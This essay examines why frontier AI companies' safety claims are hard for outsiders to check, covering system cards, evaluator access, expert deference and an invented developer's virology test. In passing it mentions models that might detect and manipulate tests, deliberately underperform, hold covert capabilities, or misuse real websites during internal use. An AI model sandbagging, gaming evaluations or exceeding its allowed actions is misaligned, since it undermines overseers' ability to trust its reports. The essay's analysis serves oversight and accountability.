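# Why insider expertise makes AI companies' safety claims hard to contest

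## What AI companies claim about safety, and who can check it

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best at the time. When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes an account of how it tested the model and why it considers the release safe enough. Most of the public evidence about whether a release is safe comes from these accounts. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a model, or some use of it, carries no more than a stated level of risk. Governments, customers and people who never use the product all have a stake in whether such claims are right, but few of them can do much to check them.

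AI companies' safety claims are hard to contest for four reasons. Outsiders never receive much of the relevant information, and rules or contracts keep some of the rest secret. Developers also have prestige, so audiences tend to believe them. Finally, few people both understand the tests and are free to criticize them. These obstacles often occur together, but fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

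### What a developer publishes

The first document, a safety framework, usually predates the model. It is a policy that sets out which abilities would worry the company and what the company will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on these voluntary policies.

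A framework relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance by the developer, at which stricter safeguards are required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has several. One concerns models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns AI research, and a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

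OpenAI uses two capability levels, High for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That made Astra the company's first model at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards.

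The developer writes these thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite them. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, after Astra neared the Critical level. Companies can have good reason to revise their thresholds, since the early ones were guesses about models nobody had yet built. But anyone who wants to hold a company to its threshold must first check which version was in force.

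Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a model to report their tests and their case for releasing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes adoption of these cards as uneven and adds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

A risk report is longer and more argumentative. The developer uses evidence to argue that a particular risk is low, or says how high it is. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August is a good example. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, consists largely of eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.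 A list of limitations and an overall assessment follow. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate.

Aviation and nuclear engineers use a stricter version of this called a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those industries will be hard.

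### How a safety claim is built

Most safety claims have three steps: test results, an inference from them about what the model can or will do, and a conclusion about risk. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in biology tests the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had counted as disqualifying. The company inferred that those weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts. It concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, and that the safeguards already in use on similar models would be sufficient.

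Such reasoning can fail. Suppose a developer called Larkspur wants to know whether its new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. It gives the model 100 written questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The model gets 30 right, while working virologists average 60. Larkspur infers that the model cannot do a virologist's job and concludes that releasing it is low-risk.

Larkspur's score of 30 may be too low because of poor elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. The model may have had only one try per question and no search tools. If it answers a question correctly one time in ten, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A user who can recognize a right answer benefits from those extra tries, but Larkspur's test would measure only the 10% chance of success on a single try.

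In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. Testers had not taken the best of many attempts, or had not prompted the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. The highest setting also doesn't always produce the best result. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "high" effort, not "max" as originally stated. Anthropic raises a more troubling possibility in its scaling policy, that future models may be able to detect a test and manipulate it.

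Even if the score of 30 is accurate, Larkspur's inference can be wrong, because a beginner may not need a virologist. The beginner may need help at the three or four points where beginners usually get stuck, and the model's 30 correct answers might cover exactly those. Conversely, a model that scores 80 might add little danger, because someone who can answer written questions may be very bad at lab work.

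Real test results also leave room for interpretation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews an exercise in which teams worked on two scientific scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz, an independent writer who covers each major system card at length, agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. Without that number, readers can see that the scores went up but can't tell whether they went up enough to change the decision. Anthropic has conceded something similar about its threshold for AI research, writing in February 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it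 was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The last step, from ability to risk, depends on factors that no test of ability covers, such as how many people will use the model, whether someone could steal it, and whether the filters work. Safeguards matter so much here that Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. Both have the same underlying ability, so any difference in risk depends on who has access and which safeguards are running.

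Developers check safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or other AI models play the attacker and try to get a model to do what it should refuse to do. Elicitation, by contrast, tries to find the most a model can do. A negative result from either is only as strong as the effort behind it. Brundage and colleagues note that red-teaming results depend on the skill of the attackers. To judge Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its restrictions) in Opus 5.5, a reader needs to know who looked and for how long.

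Safeguards can also be off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes the fact in its title from the August risk report. The gap lasted 11 months. If Larkspur's conclusion of "low" assumed that filters were working everywhere, a lapse like this would undermine it, even if the test and the inference were sound.

### Who does the checking

An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. The best known are specialist nonprofits such as METR, which measures what models can do and reviews developers' risk reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors for a pilot that began in November 2026. The pilot is one of several recent attempts at something closer to an audit. Governments also have their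 own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding problems before release that developers then fixed, which is decent evidence that outside testing can find problems a company didn't know about.

Other checkers work mostly from documents. Academics both test models and read documents, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research center, deliberately did not test the models. It compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. Journalists and independent readers like Mowshowitz search the same documents for gaps, contradictions and unannounced changes, and they can be very good at it. But Constantin could report the missing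 filters because Anthropic had disclosed them, and close reading can't reveal a test that a company ran but didn't report.

### Four asymmetries

Information access depends on what the company shares with outsiders. Most evaluators get what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its replies, much as a paying customer can. They do not see how the company trained the model, the logs of its use inside the company, or the internal discussion before release. A few government testers have also seen internal documents and the model's written reasoning. Other outsiders can read Larkspur's score of 30 but can't see the internal evidence behind it.

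Secrecy covers information that someone withholds, or may not repeat, under a rule or contract. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a risk report for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. Contracts between developers and evaluators are often confidential, so the public may not know what an evaluator agreed to leave out. Some give the developer publication review, which is the right to read, redact or block an evaluator's report before it is published.

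Limits on what outside reviewers can see are separate from limits on what they can disclose, as METR's work in October 2026 shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers' access was still narrow because they had worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, a full external reviewer would see nearly everything in a risk report but would have to keep quiet about confidential matters such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

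Prestige is the credit a speaker gets for their reputation or employer. It affects the audience, while the other three affect the checker. If a senior scientist at a famous laboratory and a blogger published identical criticisms of Larkspur's test, many readers would accept the scientist's and ignore the blogger's. Both reactions are deference, which means accepting or dismissing a point because of who made it, without checking the grounds. Deference is often sensible, since the senior scientist probably does know more, and philosophers have proposed tests for when it is. Evaluators benefit from prestige too. Anthropic says it wants its reviewers' judgments to carry weight with the public.

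Few people are both able and free to check AI companies' safety claims, as Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers illustrate. Reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including how those tests can mislead. A reviewing organization may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for its revenue and reputation. Individual reviewers may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic adds that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review.

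Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire and keep people with the expertise to check safety claims, and that private evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. This reliance weakens evaluators' independence, meaning their freedom from the developer in money, careers, personal relations, access and the right to publish. It is also unclear what a qualified evaluator should know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found that AI evaluation still lacked a rigorous science.

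The four problems differ in what would fix them. Giving every qualified evaluator Larkspur's logs and test questions would largely solve the access problem, but the evaluators might still be under contract not to quote them. If Larkspur ended those contracts, someone would still have to find a few dozen virologists and AI testers with no stake in the outcome, and persuade the public to listen to them over Larkspur.

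### Uncheckable claims can be true

A claim that outsiders cannot contest may still be correct. Larkspur's questions may be well chosen, its filters sound and its model useless to a beginner, but a reader outside the company could not confirm any of it. Similarly, Anthropic counts a risk report as "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions", whether or not those conclusions are right.

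Some of the withholding is hard to object to. A full set of questions about growing viruses, with model answers, would help people who want to cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude misused real websites, but leaves out the names of the organizations involved because they asked not to be named and naming them could have exposed security weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders who treat every such omission as evidence of danger will often be wrong.

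It would be equally wrong to treat a claim as confirmed because nobody has refuted it, when nobody was able to. Developers sometimes report against their own interest. OpenAI placed Astra at the level that required the company to add safeguards, and Anthropic disclosed both its weak elicitation and its missing filters. They deserve some credit for candor, but it is difficult for outsiders to judge how much, because they see only the admissions that a company chose to make.

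## How an outsider can judge an expert

Most people who rely on a developer's safety claim will never check it, and many could not if they tried. Philosophers and sociologists have studied for decades when such reliance is reasonable and what non-experts can look at instead of the evidence. They mostly had doctors, physicists and expert witnesses in mind, and only some of their advice applies to AI companies.

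### Believing what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Suppose person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none. B may still have good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe it, for instance because B knows that A has done the necessary research. Hardwig argues that this can make B's belief in the claim rational, even if B could not do the research, judge its quality or understand its results. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

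B's reasons for believing the claim concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of people who rely on one another therefore has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Even experts spend much of their time in B's position. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. An executive who signs off a risk report is presumably in the same position for most of its contents.

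Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson can raise an objection, even a devastating one, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. On this view, the reader of a system card may ask questions but should generally accept the answers.

Hardwig allows that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. These objections count for more from a layperson than from a peer, because peers can find an expert's bias by testing the argument directly, while a layperson can judge only the expert. A frontier developer has an obvious financial stake in the claim that its product is safe, and few outside peers are in a position to test its argument. Hardwig's case for deference is therefore stronger for a developer's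 account of how it ran a test than for its conclusion that the model is safe to release.

When experts disagree, Hardwig advises the layperson only to suspend belief or, if that is impossible, to settle the matter on some basis that isn't rational.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that a novice faced with two experts who disagree can sometimes be justified in trusting one more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including their credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. For Larkspur, the invented developer whose model answered 30 of 100 virology questions, the two experts might be the company's head of safety, who calls the model low-risk, and an outside tester who disagrees.

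Goldman divides experts' statements into esoteric ones, which only experts can judge, and exoteric ones, which a novice can check. The premises a safety claim depends on most are usually esoteric, such as that a model with 30 right answers is too weak to help a beginner. But a novice can still watch how the argument goes. If the tester rebuts every point Larkspur makes, and Larkspur never rebuts the tester, Goldman would take this "dialectical superiority" as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the tester knows more. He is wary of quick and polished answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

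Dialectical superiority is hard to judge when one side holds most of the records. If Larkspur replies that its internal logs show otherwise, the tester can't rebut this, and a novice could easily mistake better access for better expertise. Larkspur can also lose an exchange unfairly when its best answer would reveal a dangerous test question. The exoteric parts are a safer guide because anyone patient enough can check whether a document contradicts itself, whether a threshold changed between versions, and whether the developer said in advance what result would have changed its decision.

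Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because a university certifies people who have mastered what the certifiers consider fundamental. Credentials are only as reliable as the certifiers' own knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials. No established body certifies AI evaluators, so the most impressive credential is often a job at a frontier developer, which is also a reason to suspect bias. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone knows virology, but not that she can get a model to show its full ability.

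Third parties also rate developers directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies against a long list of criteria. One framework got half marks for justifying its elicitation methods (ways of drawing out a model's full capabilities), because it named techniques such as prompt engineering and fine-tuning (further training) without showing that they would match what an attacker might try. Such ratings help readers who wouldn't know what to look for, but a developer with a well-written policy can still test a particular model badly.

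An expert's interests are the easiest of the five for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have backed the drugs they expected to do well, or left bad results unpublished, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. Even so, a reader has reason to give less weight to a favorable company-funded study.

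Outsiders can check for interests behind safety claims too, since nobody needs access to Larkspur's files to know that it sells the model. It is much harder to decide how much to discount Larkspur's claims for that reason. The outside tester may also have interests, such as contracts with other developers or a career built on warning about AI. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to attract funding. Agreement within the field would then hide the bias.

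Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later, which Goldman describes as an esoteric statement becoming exoteric. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right probably knows something that other people don't.

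Track records are weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose Larkspur puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 5%. A year without one is 99% likely under Larkspur's estimate and 95% likely under the true figure, so a quiet year favors Larkspur's estimate by a factor of only 1.04. Five quiet years favor it by a factor of about 1.2, and by then Larkspur would have replaced the model several times. Narrower claims, such as that a filter was running or that a published score was correct, are a better test. Anthropic's record on such claims includes the missing filters and the corrected benchmark result for Fable 5.

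### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Agreement among experts is the easiest kind of evidence for developers to produce, because they can hire reviewers. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that two approvals may be no better than one. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

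In an invented example, a reader thinks before any review that the odds that Larkspur's model is safe are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A reviewer approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. An approval therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises them to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

Now suppose that Larkspur commissioned three independent reviews and reveals only that one reviewer approved. If it would have done this whenever at least one approval came in, the reader has learned only that not all three reviewers refused. The chance of at least one approval is

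- 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 if the model is safe
- 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 if it is unsafe.

The factor falls from 3 to about 1.5, so the probability of safety is about 86%. With ten secret reviews, the probability would be barely above the original 80%. If Larkspur had instead disclosed that the other two reviewers refused, it would drop to about 20%. A reader who doesn't know how many reviews there were can't tell which of these figures to use, even if the published review is honest and competent.

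A second published approval may also add very little. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and works independently, the odds that the model is safe triple again, to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. But if both reviewers read the same internal report and the second approves whenever the first does, the second approval was certain after the first, whether or not the model is safe, so the probability stays at 92%. Goldman compares this to a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's word.

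A second approval can add nothing even if the second reviewer sometimes disagrees with the first. Given the first approval, the second reviewer might agree 80% of the time, or 40%, but the agreement is evidence of safety only if it is more likely when the model is safe. Someone who rereads the same report critically can meet this condition by catching a bad inference. If, given the first approval, that person approves 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, the probability that the model is safe rises to about 93%. But careful reading won't reveal that a test result in the report is wrong because the model had no search tools. To catch that, the reviewer needs to run a new test or see the original logs. An outsider therefore learns more from asking what each reviewer examined than from counting approvals.

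David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for instance, when the followers chose their guru and are good at choosing. That exception probably matters little for a reviewer whom a developer hires to read its report, since the reviewer did not pick that report as the most reliable of several.

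The probabilities are the weakest part of the example, because nobody has a long record of reviewers' approvals to estimate them from. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult but thought the attempt could improve the safety case.

### The hopeful view

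Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes. In her view, people should ask whether the speakers have expertise, whether they are honest, and whether they respond to evidence and argument from others who know the field, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree.

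A paper from the Reuters Institute (2026) sets out Anderson's criteria for journalists who have to choose between experts. She ranks expertise on an eight-step scale that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to leaders of the field in question. Conflicts of interest and cherry-picked data count against honesty. On responsiveness, she marks people down for repeating a claim after someone has refuted it, for going to the press before making their case to experts, and for refusing to share data or methods "for no good reason".

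The method works very well for climate change. Anderson tried it, mainly by following links from Wikipedia, and quickly found reviews of the literature, statements from 32 national science academies, and a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

Anderson's tests work much less well for the safety of a new AI model than for climate science. Thousands of climate researchers in many countries check one another's data, while the people who have seen the full evidence about a new model mostly work for the company that made it. A developer that announces a model and its safety case on the same day has gone to the public before making its case to outside experts, which is a bad sign by Anderson's test. Her test about sharing data counts against experts who withhold it for "no good reason". Developers often have a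 good reason, but an outsider usually can't tell whether it justifies withholding everything they withheld.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus. This is sensible for someone who is merely curious, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model, or a government deciding whether to restrict it, has to act before then.

Anderson also concedes that people who can judge experts well often don't. She cites experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs of supposed climate authors along with their strong academic credentials. When an author called climate risk high, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered the author a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second considered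 them trustworthy experts. More recently, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* has questioned whether novices who assess experts in Goldman's way reliably reach better-justified judgments.

### Who counts as an expert

These philosophers mostly treat expertise as a matter of degree. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), distinguish kinds of expertise by what a person can do with it. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it, while people with interactional expertise can discuss the work with its practitioners and ask them good questions. Collins and Evans modeled interactional expertise on their own experience of learning enough physics to study physicists but rarely enough to do physics.

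In AI, someone who trains or tests frontier models has contributory expertise, and a journalist who has read every system card and interviewed many of the people behind them may have interactional expertise. Someone can also have contributory expertise in one part of a safety claim but not another. Larkspur's virologists know where beginners get stuck in a laboratory, but may be bad at prompting a model. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field. An evaluator who has learned enough virology to question virologists well could therefore design a good test with them, even if the virologists know nothing about AI.

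This scheme gives some critics more standing than their qualifications would suggest. Collins and Evans cite Brian Wynne's study of English sheep farmers, who knew things about their land that government scientists had missed, and Steven Epstein's account of AIDS activists who learned the language of clinical trials. The scheme also gives famous scientists less standing, because Collins and Evans argue that outside their own specialties, scientists have no more technical authority than other citizens. By that standard, a physics Nobel laureate's endorsement of Larkspur's virology test should carry no special weight. Collins and Evans later described their theory as a case against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

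They also argue that "distance lends enchantment". Scientists outside a dispute become certain sooner than those in the middle of it, because they hear a simplified version while those involved hear all the objections. Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, found a similar pattern around missile technology, which he called the certainty trough. Larkspur's sales staff may thus be sincerely more confident in its test than the people who ran it, so a reader judging the result should try to find out what the testers thought.

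The testers know more partly because they have tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines this as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but haven't put, or can't put, into words or diagrams. Sometimes scientists keep a technique secret. In other cases they don't realize that a habit matters, or that a newcomer needs to hear about it.

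Collins's case concerns the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals, which measures how long a crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. Around 1980 a team in Moscow began reporting values of up to 400 million, but until 1999 no Western laboratory got above about 50 million. In 1998 researchers from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The physicist left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting past about 20 million. When they wrote to Moscow for help, the physicist checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence almost as disproof. But the Glasgow team had watched the physicist work and trusted him, and during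 another visit in June 1999 they measured a Q of over 100 million.

Mistakes in this experiment nearly always lowered the reading, because there are many ways for a vibrating crystal to lose energy and few ways to add it by accident. Poor elicitation likewise lowers the score on an AI ability test, and a low score suits a company that wants to show a model is harmless.

During the week in the laboratory, the Glasgow researchers learned some of the Moscow team's skill. They also came to trust the team's results well before there was any high reading, and that trust turned out to be deserved. An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices will probably gain both the skill and the trust as well. Regulators can be in a similar position. John Downer, who studies aviation, has argued that they often assess an aircraft by assessing the people who built it.

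### When two tests disagree

An outsider who repeats a company's test may not be able to settle a disputed safety claim. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, explains why with an argument he calls the experimenter's regress. We can't know whether a difficult experiment has found something real unless we know the experimenters did it properly. Because so much of the skill is tacit, the only reliable sign that they did is that they got the right result. When people disagree about what the right result is, they have no independent way to tell a good experiment from a bad one.

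Collins developed the idea while studying the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Other groups found nothing, but Weber's defenders could reply that those groups had built poor detectors. According to Collins, negative results alone did not discredit the claim; some scientists also worked hard to get their colleagues to agree on which experiments were competent.

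With AI models, elicitation takes the place of experimental skill. Suppose an outside team gives Larkspur's model the same 100 questions and it gets 55 right instead of 30. The team says that Larkspur's elicitation was poor. Larkspur replies that the team gave the model help that no beginner could give. The dispute can also run the other way. If a developer announces that a model is dangerously capable and outside academics get mediocre scores, the developer will say that the academics don't know how to use it, and it may be right. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, elicitation affected the results far more than the model version did. It concludes that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation used is only a claim about one testing setup.

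The regress is less symmetrical here than it was for Weber, because a high score settles more than a low one. A positive reading from his detector could have been noise. But if Larkspur's model answers 55 questions correctly, and the questions and answers weren't in its training data, then it can answer them, whatever Larkspur's own testers managed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's ability test a lower bound for this reason, since someone with better tools, more computing power or other ideas may get more out of the model. Larkspur could still argue that the outsiders' methods were unrealistic, but the dispute would then be about who could copy those methods, which is easier to investigate. Two teams can agree on a low score and both be wrong, especially if the model deliberately underperforms.

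Some philosophers think that Collins makes the regress sound harder to escape than it is. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes Allan Franklin's reply that physicists can calibrate an instrument, for example by feeding it a known signal and checking that it responds correctly, and so validate its results independently of how anyone interprets them. In similar tests, a few gravitational-wave researchers later secretly inserted fake signals into the detectors' data for their colleagues to find. Collins followed two of these exercises and observed that the analysts still had to agree on assumptions that no calculation could prove.

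AI testers could do the same. Someone could train a model to have a hidden ability and ask both Larkspur's team and the outsiders to find it. If either team missed it, readers would have good reason to discount that team's other low scores. A success would be less informative, since a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Equal access would also help. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access for outside testers, covering the model, information about it, and time. If the outsiders had the same version of the model as Larkspur, the same tools and as much time, each team could rerun the other's test and find out what caused the gap between 30 and 55. They might still disagree about what a beginner could do with those answers. Physicists argued over gravitational waves for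 nearly half a century before the 2015 detection, which no mainstream physicist doubts. But AI developers replace their models within months, so many disputes about what a model can do will probably lapse before anyone settles them.

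## System cards: what a reader can verify

A system card is the closest most outsiders will get to a developer's test records. They can check some of its claims themselves, but others depend on materials that the developer has kept private. System cards have grown from a page or two to several hundred pages, but their safety claims are still among the hardest to check.

### From two pages to 319

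*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that developers had no standard way to report how a model performed, so users often learned little about what it was for or where it might fail. To help people choose a model, the paper proposed a record of one to two pages for each released model, with measures that could reveal bias. One example was a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Someone with a set of labeled photographs could probably check a card like that in an afternoon.

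Developers of large language models kept the card format but expanded it to cover the whole product, including its filters, and to defend the decision to release it. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), publishing test results in these cards builds public trust by backing up safety claims and lets outsiders scrutinize the methods.

In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared what seven companies had published about their leading models. "Frontier risks" here means dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

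| Model | Length of card or report (pages) | Pages on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 122 | 36 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 12.5 | 0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | no card found | – |

Meta's single page mentioned tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks but gave no numerical results. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319 pages by June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, noted that it left out the model's size, architecture and training data.

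### What it takes to check a claim

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, claims in its published system card that its model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, that the model answered 30 of 100 virology questions correctly, and that the company's filters screened every conversation last month.

Anyone with an account can test the refusals. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a claim "prompt-testable" if someone can write prompts whose answers would be evidence for or against it, and proposes using the claims in system cards as specifications for such tests. A refusal is fairly easy to recognize. If Larkspur claimed instead that its model gives supportive answers to people in distress, a tester would have to judge whether the answers were supportive.

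To check the score of 30, an outsider needs the questions, the marking rules, the number of tries and the tools the model had. They may also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because developers often test dangerous abilities on such a version, and the public usually can't get one. An outsider who gets a score of 10 from the public version hasn't contradicted Larkspur, because refusals could account for the difference. Outsiders also can't find out by prompting the model whether the filters were running last month, because only Larkspur has the logs.

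*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts safety claims by the materials a reader needs to evaluate them, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, set standards for publishing them. It covers claims that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that the developer has tested it enough to release it. Claims of sufficient testing are especially hard to check because they depend on tests that nobody ran.

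*From Claim to Check*, Archie Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tried to measure how many published claims outsiders can check using only the information released with them. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and readers' lack of access to the context of the test. Some of these are much easier to fix than others. Larkspur can rewrite a sentence that calls its model "low-risk" without saying compared with what, and it can add the number of tries to a score that was reported without it. But if it ran the test on a version that no outsider can use, better writing won't let readers check the result.

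The 21% figure is rough. Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, and it covers fewer than four claims per document, so the result depends heavily on which claims were chosen. A sample of public benchmark scores would probably contain more verifiable claims than a sample of statements about overall risk. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Another researcher's rubric might also classify some claims differently.

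A second ICML paper, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, used a larger sample. Like the first, it measured how well claims were supported, not whether they were true. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by the benchmark project HELM. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Many developers on Hugging Face are small, so these numbers may not apply to OpenAI or Google.

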